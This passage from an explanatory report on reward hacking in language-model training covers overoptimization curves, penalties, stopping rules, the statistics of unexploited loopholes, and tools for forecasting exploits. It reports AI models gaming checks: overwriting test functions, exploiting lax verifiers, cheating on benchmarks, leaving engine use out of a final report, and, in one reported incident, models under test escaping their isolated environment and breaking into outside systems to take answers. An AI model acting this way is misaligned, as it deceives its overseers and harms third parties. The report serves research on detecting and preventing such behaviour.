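| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.97 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 |
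| 400 | out of reach | – | 0.01 |

At a KL divergence of 16, best-of-n has lost everything it gained, while reinforcement learning is still improving. Gao and colleagues found a similar difference in their data and warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. They found that the two methods looked more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward instead.

The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to β. If β were 0.13 instead of 0.15, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 55 to about 137. A developer could estimate β from smaller reward models, because β changes smoothly with model size, but even a modest error would misplace the stopping point.

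Gao and colleagues found that a distance penalty did not improve the trade-off. In their runs, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

More preference data makes it safe to go further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy with a maximum KL divergence of K. They prove that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

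√(min(log M, K))

By this formula, ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the peak true reward, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew in line with √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy model. They tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting existing samples, but did not train a policy.

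### Why the true reward turns down

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true reward. Suppose each output's proxy reward is the sum of its true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. As proxy reward rises, true reward then rises half as much on average, rather than falling.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping.

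Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can fall even when the proxy's flaw is the same everywhere. A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, and the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°, the true reward also rises at first. When training reaches a face, it turns and moves along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

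The cleaning robot can illustrate this if it has only an attic and a kitchen to clean. Cleaning each room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. The attic takes an hour, the kitchen takes half an hour, and the battery allows an average of one hour of cleaning a day. The robot starts by cleaning the attic on 25% of days and the kitchen on 50%, for an average true reward of 0.75 a day.

Training first makes the robot clean the attic more often, until it cleans the attic on 75% of days and the kitchen still on 50%. The true reward rises to 1.25. The battery is now fully used, so the robot must give up two kitchen cleanings for each extra attic cleaning. It ends up cleaning the attic every day and the kitchen never, and the true reward falls to 1.

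### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues turn this geometry into a stopping rule. At each step, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in visit counts, and stops before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

Here θ is the largest angle the developer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. The length is that of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect how it ranks policies.

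For the robot, the proxy is [1, 0] and the true reward is [1, 1]. The angle between them is 45° and the proxy's length is 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. While only the attic cleaning increases, the ratio is 1 and training continues. Along the battery limit, raising attic cleaning by 0.1 lowers kitchen cleaning by 0.2. The distance moved is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22, and the ratio is 0.45, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training at the peak of 1.25.

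If the kitchen took two hours instead, skipping one kitchen cleaning would free enough time for two attic cleanings. The ratio would be 0.89, so training would continue, and the true reward would rise.

The guarantee holds only if θ is a correct upper limit on the angle. If the developer sets θ too low, the rule may not prevent a fall in true reward. If θ is well above the real angle, the rule can stop too soon. Suppose the kitchen still takes half an hour but is worth only 0.2. The real angle is then about 11°, and giving up the kitchen for the attic would raise the true reward. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 45° would still stop at the battery limit, with a true reward of 0.85 instead of 1.

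In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it often lost a lot of reward, on average about 10% in randomly generated environments and 44% in one where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The rule also requires visit counts, which a developer can only estimate in a large environment, so it would be hard to apply to a language model.

### Rare but enormous rewards

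Developers often limit optimization by penalizing a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, on the assumption that a policy close to a sensible starting point can't behave very badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that as x grows, the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, but bring essentially no more true reward than it does.

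Suppose the designer rewards the robot for the amount of dust its sensor reports, and the sensor sometimes misfires and reports a huge amount, x. To add 10 to its average reward, the robot must trigger this misfire on a share 10/x of days. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy already triggers it:

| Size of the misfire, x | KL divergence if the starting chance is 1/x² | KL divergence if the starting chance is e^(−x) |
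|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, exploiting larger misfires incurs a smaller penalty. A robot that exploits the largest misfire behaves normally on all but one day in 100,000, so its cleaning barely changes. With the light tail, the penalty never falls much below 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

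The robot with the faulty battery trade-off meets only one of these conditions, the light tail. Its proxy error is −1 when it cleans the kitchen and 0 otherwise, so the error is bounded. But the error and the true reward are not independent, because cleaning the kitchen changes both. The true reward also has a ceiling. The reassuring result therefore doesn't apply, and the robot's true reward falls.

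The same is true of verifiers that score answers 0 or 1. Their errors can't be enormous, but they depend on the true reward, because a verifier can wrongly accept only a wrong answer. A KL penalty might keep a policy away from lone braces, but Kwa and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee it.

Even when a proxy's errors average zero, it matters whether they are independent of true quality. Suppose a proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest proxy scores will then mostly go to middling outputs with large positive errors.

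Kwa and colleagues prove that the harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. In most of their tests, the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found only sequences that the starting policy was extremely unlikely to write. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting policy, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. A stronger search might have found worse cases. If reward models have light tails, the falls that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the true reward are not independent.

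A different penalty can help. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities under the new policy and subtracts one:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

In all three heavy-tailed rows of the table, this divergence is about 100, so the robot could not reduce the penalty by choosing a larger misfire. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the divergence to the states a policy visits, not just to its actions, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In their experiments, penalties on visited states gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions, and the chi-squared version was often better than KL.

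### Training longer against a weak verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation during training with more recent models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. A second language model, the verifier, judged which criteria each answer met. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed more closely with a panel of three frontier models, in the other.

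Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit on 300 test questions. They counted a credit as undeserved if all three panel members rejected it.

| Verifier | Questions | Undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | Stayed at 15–21% |
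| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed at 19–28% |

The share of undeserved credit could rise because exploits multiply or because genuine improvements run out. With the weak verifier, the panel's scores levelled off while the verifier's scores kept rising, so genuine improvements had at least become scarce. The kinds of mistake the verifier made hardly changed during training. It gave answers credit for criteria they met only in part, for claims they never stated, and for content that was merely on topic.

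Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200, with a score of 0.293, and by step 450 had lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained against the strong verifier was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A stopping point that suits one verifier can therefore be too late or too early for another. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, so the exact step of the peak may be partly due to chance.

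*Verifier Errors in RLVR* helps explain how a policy can improve and then decline under an unchanged verifier. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, accuracy equals the acceptance rate times the fraction of accepted outputs that are not hacks. If acceptance rises from 80% to 82% while hacks grow from 20% to 25% of accepted outputs, accuracy falls from 64% to 61.5%. Early in training, acceptance can rise quickly enough to outweigh a growing share of hacks, but later it has less room to rise.

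In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it didn't show when the panel's score peaked. For a better signal, they sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. That is precise enough to prevent a long decline, but not to find the best checkpoint.

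Even the strong verifier rewarded some of the wrong things, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including content and under 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

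## Whether a loophole that nobody has exploited is safe

A developer may know of a loophole in a reward and have no record of any policy exploiting it. That is not enough to conclude either that training will eventually find the loophole or that the loophole is harmless.

### "It is hackable, so it will be hacked"

Spelled out, the pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The proxy ranks some pair of available policies in the wrong order.
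2. This error allows an exploit that earns more proxy reward than the policy's other outputs do on average.
3. The policy tries the exploit often enough during training for the rewards to have an effect.
4. Those rewards make the exploit more and more common.

Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the ranking error is almost certain when policies can act at random. When a flaw goes unexploited, it is usually because the policy doesn't try the exploit often enough. This was the case when Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary model against a judge that accepted braces, and probably for most of the six models in *Countdown-Code* that never learned to edit their tests. EleutherAI also struggled to get models to hack, even though its testbed had 26 types of exploit.

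An exploit that is rewarded regularly can also fail to spread because another exploit takes over. On hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, ten exploits failed to spread although their exposure was above 1.92, the lowest level at which any exploit took hold. In nine of those cases, an exploit with higher exposure took over instead.

The argument is much stronger when an exploit is simple and works on every prompt. *Steering RL Training* describes an environment in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned reward for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. In every run the researchers observed, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps, without any prompting or prior training to hack. When evaluated afterward, it hacked 79% of the time. The researchers designed the environment to bring out hacking, so the result doesn't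 show how often models would learn to hack on ordinary tasks.

Exploitation is also reasonable to expect when somebody is looking for flaws on purpose. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents. They also built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task. A search like this doesn't depend on a policy finding the flaw by chance while it tries to do something else.

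### "It has not been hacked, so it is safe"

The optimistic argument also needs four premises:

1. Nobody has seen a policy exploit the loophole.
2. If a policy had exploited it, somebody would have noticed.
3. A policy that has not exploited the loophole so far has a negligible chance of doing so.
4. The policy and its conditions of use will stay the same.

Catalogues of exploits are so incomplete partly because people miss exploits, and even a systematic search can miss some. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read the full record of each run in a set of evaluations and label any cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the models attempted to cheat, though AISI hadn't prompted them to. AISI tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified, but still treats the detected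 rates as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases.

The most serious mistake in calling an unexploited loophole safe is assuming that conditions will stay the same. After the run with only five junk answers, a developer might have declared the judge safe. But the same judge led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems when the starting policies produced junk more often. The nine exploits that lost to a better option went unexploited partly because that option was available, so a developer who blocks it could lead agents to use them.

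### What zero cases can show

Even if nothing changes, a clean record only limits how common an exploit can be. Suppose a policy attempts an exploit at a constant rate p, and a developer draws n independent outputs and sees no attempt. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

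If a sample of size n contains no attempts to exploit the loophole, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of attempts is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would contain no attempts.

| Outputs with no attempt | Highest rate, at 95% confidence | Attempts this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 million |
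| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750,000 |
| 76,800 | 0.0039% | 39,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A run of 76,800 outputs with no attempts would thus still be consistent with up to about 39,000 attempts in a billion uses. Lyu and colleagues' run had five attempts, which raises the upper limit to about 10.5/76,800, or 137,000 in a billion.

A training log also puts a looser limit on the finished policy's exploit rate than the log's length suggests, because the policy changes at every step. The 76,800 outputs came from 300 slightly different policies, and only the last 256 came from one close to the finished policy. Even if none of those 256 was an exploit, the finished policy could exploit the loophole in up to 1.2% of its outputs. A developer who wants a tighter limit has to sample new outputs from the finished policy.

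The outputs aren't fully independent either. Lyu and colleagues drew their training prompts from a pool of 2,229 hard problems and sampled eight answers each time. If a model always attempts an exploit on one kind of problem and never on others, repeated answers to the same problem add no information, and the relevant n is at most 2,229. Even with no attempts observed, up to 0.13% of problems could be of that kind, or about 1.3 million in a billion.

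The limit is even higher if the monitor misses some attempts. If it detects only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s × n), so missing half of the attempts doubles the limit. A monitor that searches only for known exploits provides no limit for unknown ones.

A clean record may still be enough assurance if the policy will see limited use and a single exploit attempt would do little harm. For example, if a developer draws 76,800 outputs from a finished policy, finds no exploits, and then uses the same policy on 10,000 more prompts of the same kind, the expected number of attempts is at most 0.4. The same record is much less reassuring if the policy will answer a billion prompts or if one attempt could be disastrous.

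### Changing the conditions

A small change in the instructions can make the difference between a model never exploiting a loophole and always exploiting it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a very strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", but Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

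Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the file, didn't use the engine in any of five games, and lost. Five games alone exclude only rates above 45%. But 20 out of 20 implies an original rate of at least 86%, so the change in wording clearly had an effect.

Hoang doubts that the original behaviour was cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If Hoang is right, Astra did what an ambiguous instruction permitted in the 20 games, and they are not evidence of a disposition to cheat. Either way, a developer who tested only the clearer prompt would have had no warning of what Astra would do with the less clear one.

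Pressure can have a similar effect. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, in which an agent must choose between a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful tool that works. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool 2.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Under maximum pressure it chose the tool 10.5% of the time, and 40.3% when the researchers also gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, although they still told the model about its consequences. The benchmark measures dangerous choices, not reward hacking as such, but the statistical problem is the same, because no number of samples taken without pressure could have put a limit on the rate under pressure.

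### A weakness in a champion Go program

The Go program KataGo is a hard case for the optimistic argument because few programs have had so much practice. It learned by playing millions of games against itself and became far stronger than human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the second program.

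In the best-known attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. Strong players seldom create such positions, so KataGo probably had little practice with them in self-play.

The adversary's training was much better suited to finding the flaw. KataGo stayed fixed, so a trick that worked once would keep working. The adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Once the researchers had found the weakness, human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked, without further training, against other strong Go programs.

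In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, alternating rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Showing that a known exploit no longer works is therefore weak evidence that similar ones will fail.

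Beating KataGo at Go is only partly like exploiting a reward. KataGo's network estimates who is winning, much as a reward model estimates the quality of an answer, and both can be accurate on ordinary inputs but badly wrong on strange ones. If developers used KataGo's estimates to reward another program, the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges would be a loophole.

But the weakness in these experiments was in KataGo's play, not in the scoring rule. The adversary won games, as its designers wanted, so this was not reward hacking. The adversary also had only one way to succeed, whereas a language model can often earn reward by doing the task honestly, so honest work competes with the exploit. The Go experiments therefore show that a very long record without a known exploit can hide a serious weakness, but they don't suggest that ordinary training would find one, since self-play had failed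 to correct this one.

### The same loopholes, different agents

Two public tests from late 2026 exposed different agents to the same set of loopholes. If exploitation depended only on the loophole, all agents would exploit a given loophole equally often.

The AI security company Gray Swan includes a test of reward hacking, with 25 scenarios, in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading AI models on 17 criteria. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from both ends of the ranking:

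| Agent | How often it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Every agent faced the same scenarios, so the difference must come from the agents and how they were set up. The rates don't show why the agents differ. An agent may score low because it recognizes an opportunity and declines it, or because it never notices it.

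An agent with a low rate of cheating can still cheat often. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The other test, *CheatBench* (2026), comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and covers ten categories of task, including mathematical research, coding and professional office work. Each assignment makes clear that the agent should do honest work, but the researchers have planted a way to finish without doing so. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the ten categories.

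Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that the rates at launch in September ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. By the time IT Brew published *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, the lowest rate was 11%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and the next lowest was 39%.

Differences between agents' cheating rates on the same test reflect the agents, but how high the rates are also depends on the test's loopholes. Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The type of task can matter even more. According to Infobae, one Anthropic model cheated 5% of the time on certain game tasks and 100% of the time on office work. An average can hide this kind of difference. An agent that always cheated in one of ten categories and never in the others would average 10%, slightly less than Opus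 5.5's rate on CheatBench.

*CheatBench* warns against reading a low score as evidence that an agent doesn't cheat, because the score reflects only the opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted. Instructions also matter. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's researchers, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

Neither test shows what would happen if developers trained the agents on these tasks. The agents had finished training, so a successful cheat didn't make the next one more likely. In training, even the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list, 0.8% of outputs, could be enough for an exploit to take hold. At that rate, if the verifier always accepts the exploit, a step of 256 outputs will contain about two rewarded attempts. That is just above the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.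 The comparison is rough, because the 0.8% combines many different scenarios and the threshold comes from one small model.

Even if an agent often attempts an exploit in a test, training would make the attempts rarer if the verifier rejected most of them or if honest work received more reward.

### A route outside the task

CheatBench and Gray Swan's test measure exploits that somebody thought to include. In July 2026, agents took a route that their developers believed was closed. OpenAI (2026) was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

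The models broke out of the environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into its systems and obtained test solutions from a production database. OpenAI found that the models were focused on solving the benchmark and were not pursuing any wider aim.

In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the designers had misjudged which policies were available. Checking the grading code alone couldn't have revealed this exploit, because it depended on security flaws in other systems, including flaws that were unknown until the models found them. An assurance that a task has no loopholes is therefore reliable only if the designers are right about which systems the agent can reach.

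The attempts were concentrated on tasks that agents were failing to solve honestly. In a later technical report, OpenAI notes that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share information. Agents were also more likely to join in when allowed to reason for longer.

The habit developed during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. The copy earned full credit, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating of this general kind and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over the training runs behind the incident. Most of the cheating was much milder,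 such as looking up answers on public websites.

A test under ordinary product conditions might miss dangerous behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software used in its products. Suppose an agent attempts such an attack in one of every 100 runs under test conditions and one of every 10,000 under product conditions. In a thousand runs, we would expect ten attacks under test conditions, but there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none under product conditions.

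## Predicting exploitation before training

A developer planning a training run may want to predict whether the policy will exploit the proxy, which loophole it will exploit first, on which tasks, and after how many steps. Each prediction needs different evidence.

| Forecast | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the policy will exploit any loophole | The exposure of candidate exploits, and earlier runs that show how much exposure is enough |
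| Which loophole comes first | The propensity and acceptance rate of each candidate |
| On which tasks | The same two rates task by task, and how often honest attempts succeed |
| When | Exposure, and how far each reward moves the policy under the planned settings |

The cut-off for how much exposure is enough for exploitation can carry over to new judges if the rest of the training stays the same. Lyu and colleagues derived a cut-off of 1.92 from runs with four judges, and it correctly predicts whether exploitation occurred in eight of nine runs with three other judges. It fails in Prime Intellect's set-up, where "Tuesday" spread from an exposure of 0.2.

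Evidence about individual tasks often covers only the verifier. For example, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checks which programming tasks have tests that accept bad solutions, but makes no claim about the effects of training on those tasks.

### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to forecast when hacking will take over under a training recipe that nobody has run. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt.

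The main test used 992 programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could therefore write its own run_tests() that always passed and earn as much reward as it would for a correct program.

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each prompt, it tracks only the shares of outputs that are correct, hacks or anything else. Each simulated training step has four parts:

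1. Take the next prompts in the planned order.
2. Draw outputs at random according to each prompt's current shares.
3. Compare each output's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Update the shares for every prompt, including those not drawn in this step.

SimHack stores the shares as log-odds relative to the "other" category. Suppose 20% of outputs for a prompt are correct, 1% are hacks and 79% are neither. The log-odds of a hack are ln(0.01/0.79), or −4.37. If training raises this to zero without changing the log-odds of a correct answer, hacks and "other" outputs each make up 44% of the total, and correct answers fall to 11%.

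Leaving out some smoothing, the update is

change in log-odds = r × (A × D + b)

where D is how far training has already moved the log-odds and r scales with the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the changes so far, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the outputs just drawn and on fitted numbers that describe how strongly a hack or a correct answer on one prompt affects the others. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more common on problems the model hasn't yet reached.

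Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, choosing the values that made the observed shares most probable. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes that used a 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. SimHack used no training data from these recipes, only samples from the larger model before training.

To judge the forecasts, the researchers trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. They also used five of the ten runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

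| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the real order of onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when forecasting an early onset (the 20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation of a recipe can predict onset better than real runs of it because onset varies so much between repeats that the median of five runs is a noisy predictor of the median of another five. SimHack averages over 100 simulations, which removes most of the noise from its own forecast. It had almost no advantage in forecasting an early onset, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over.

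Both methods had zero error on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never reached 50% in those runs, so each run's onset was set to its last step. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

All eight recipes also used the same problems and loophole as the fitting runs, so the test covers changes in settings and model size but not new tasks or exploits.

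The forecast also takes compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The developer also needs the larger model's starting shares, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 outputs per problem. That came to about a million outputs, 17 times as many as in an average training run in their dataset. A developer can reuse these outputs for every recipe with the same starting model, so SimHack makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

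### Choosing the order of prompts

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to compare prompt orders. They designed several by hand and ran the four with the most promising forecasts, along with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most often hacked first, and most often hacked last. The simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with the four selected orders than with the simpler ones. Before that point, the model also wrote slightly more correct programs without hacking, a relative gain of 4.7%. The delay may be smaller when compared with a random order alone, because the simpler orders included easiest first, which led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. Delaying hacking gives the developer more useful training steps but doesn't remove the loophole.

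Hacking tended to start earlier when more outputs were sampled per prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because rare hacks then have more chances to appear and earn reward. In their main set-up, raising the number from 16 to 64 also quadrupled the total outputs in each step.

SimHack can also rank prompts by how strongly a hack on one prompt spreads to others. Deng and colleagues tried this with a second loophole, in which a program could earn full reward by passing the few example tests printed in the prompt. Programs with ordinary mistakes that happened to pass were fairly common. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training, and the prompts SimHack ranked highest produced programs that stored answers. The top-ranked prompt led to a program that returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

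### Why the starting rate can matter and still not settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model's initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking begins. Lyu and colleagues, however, successfully predicted the first exploit from exposure, which depends on how often the starting policy tries each exploit. The two studies held different things constant, which may explain the apparent conflict.

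Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within the same run, where the exploits competed for reward from the same judge, on the same problems and at the same learning rate. These settings could affect how quickly one exploit prevailed, but the researchers had little reason to expect them to change which one did. The researchers also used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps in every main run.

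Deng and colleagues mostly tracked one loophole across runs with different settings. Exposure accounts for some of the differences between runs. For example, quadrupling the outputs per step quadruples the expected number of rewarded hacks. But lowering the learning rate leaves exposure unchanged while each reward changes the model less, and reordering the prompts can put the most hackable problems first without changing the average exposure.

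The initial hacking rate also differs from exposure. Deng and colleagues count some failed attempts to rig the tests as hacks, and they also count correct programs that come with rigged tests. Two models with the same hacking rate can therefore earn different amounts of reward from hacks that replace honest work.

When Prime Intellect kept the settings fixed and varied only the rewarded word, words that were clearly more common at the start spread sooner. A developer can therefore use exposure to rank the exploits in a planned run, but needs earlier runs with similar settings to estimate the onset.

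### Fuzzing the verifier

Testing the verifier without training anything takes less compute. One way to do this is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers and stricter versions of them, then looked for wrong outputs that only the flawed ones accepted.

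The flawed mathematics verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers, largely because it treated the first number in the response as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut the rate to 23%, and a stricter check of the number cut it to zero on the same cases. Developers can use such results to see which repair matters most.

Ray also tested existing software. The open-source verifier math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong under the strict rules. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so whether this is a flaw depends on what the designer wants. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it failed to parse any of them, so this result doesn't show that it would catch a bad call in a format it can read.

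Fuzzing measures how often a verifier accepts each exploit, but not how often a policy would try it. Ray's simulated searchers found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, but they chose from a fixed list of templates that included exploits. A language model has to produce the exploit itself, and Lyu and colleagues' ordinary model almost never did.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in

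EleutherAI studied whether early changes in a model can predict which exploits it will learn. It fine-tuned the model on example exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning takes less compute and gives more predictable results. The forecasts were based on the first few saved versions of the model, so they required some training but not a full run.

EleutherAI estimated the probability of each exploit, even when the exploit was too rare to observe. It trained a second copy of the model to exploit, then had the original model continue from the openings of that copy's reasoning. It weighted the results by how likely the original was to write each opening. Suppose the original would write a certain opening once in 100,000 outputs, and half of its continuations are exploits. That opening adds five exploits per million outputs to the estimate, even if the original never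 writes it during the test.

These estimates were far too low early on. For the first saved version, the method estimated about three exploits per billion outputs, while direct sampling found about three per 10,000. One reason is that early exploits often looked accidental. At one early stage, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning without words such as "exploit" or "bypass", so openings that discuss how to cheat missed the most common kind of exploit.

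The trend in the estimates was more useful. All six cases that later passed a 10% exploit rate scored higher on it than any of the ten that did not. But eight of those ten came from a model trained on unrelated material, so the test mostly involved recognizing which model had practised exploits.

Fine-tuning on exploits also removes the problem of exploration, because the examples show the model what to do. It can show that a model learns an exploit easily, but not that the model would find the exploit during reinforcement learning. The result depends on the model family, as EleutherAI's earlier comparison of GPT-OSS and Qwen showed.

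In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for a different early sign: whether a model in training has learned to predict what the proxy will accept. Like EleutherAI's trend, this sign appears during training, not before it.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can estimate how likely exploits are even from a sample that contains none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of an unwanted output for each prompt, even if the model never produces it in the test. When the output is an exact string, such as a single brace, a developer can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

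Jones and colleagues then use the ten most dangerous prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a larger set. They fit a straight line between the logarithm of the number of prompts, n, and the score

−log(−log p)

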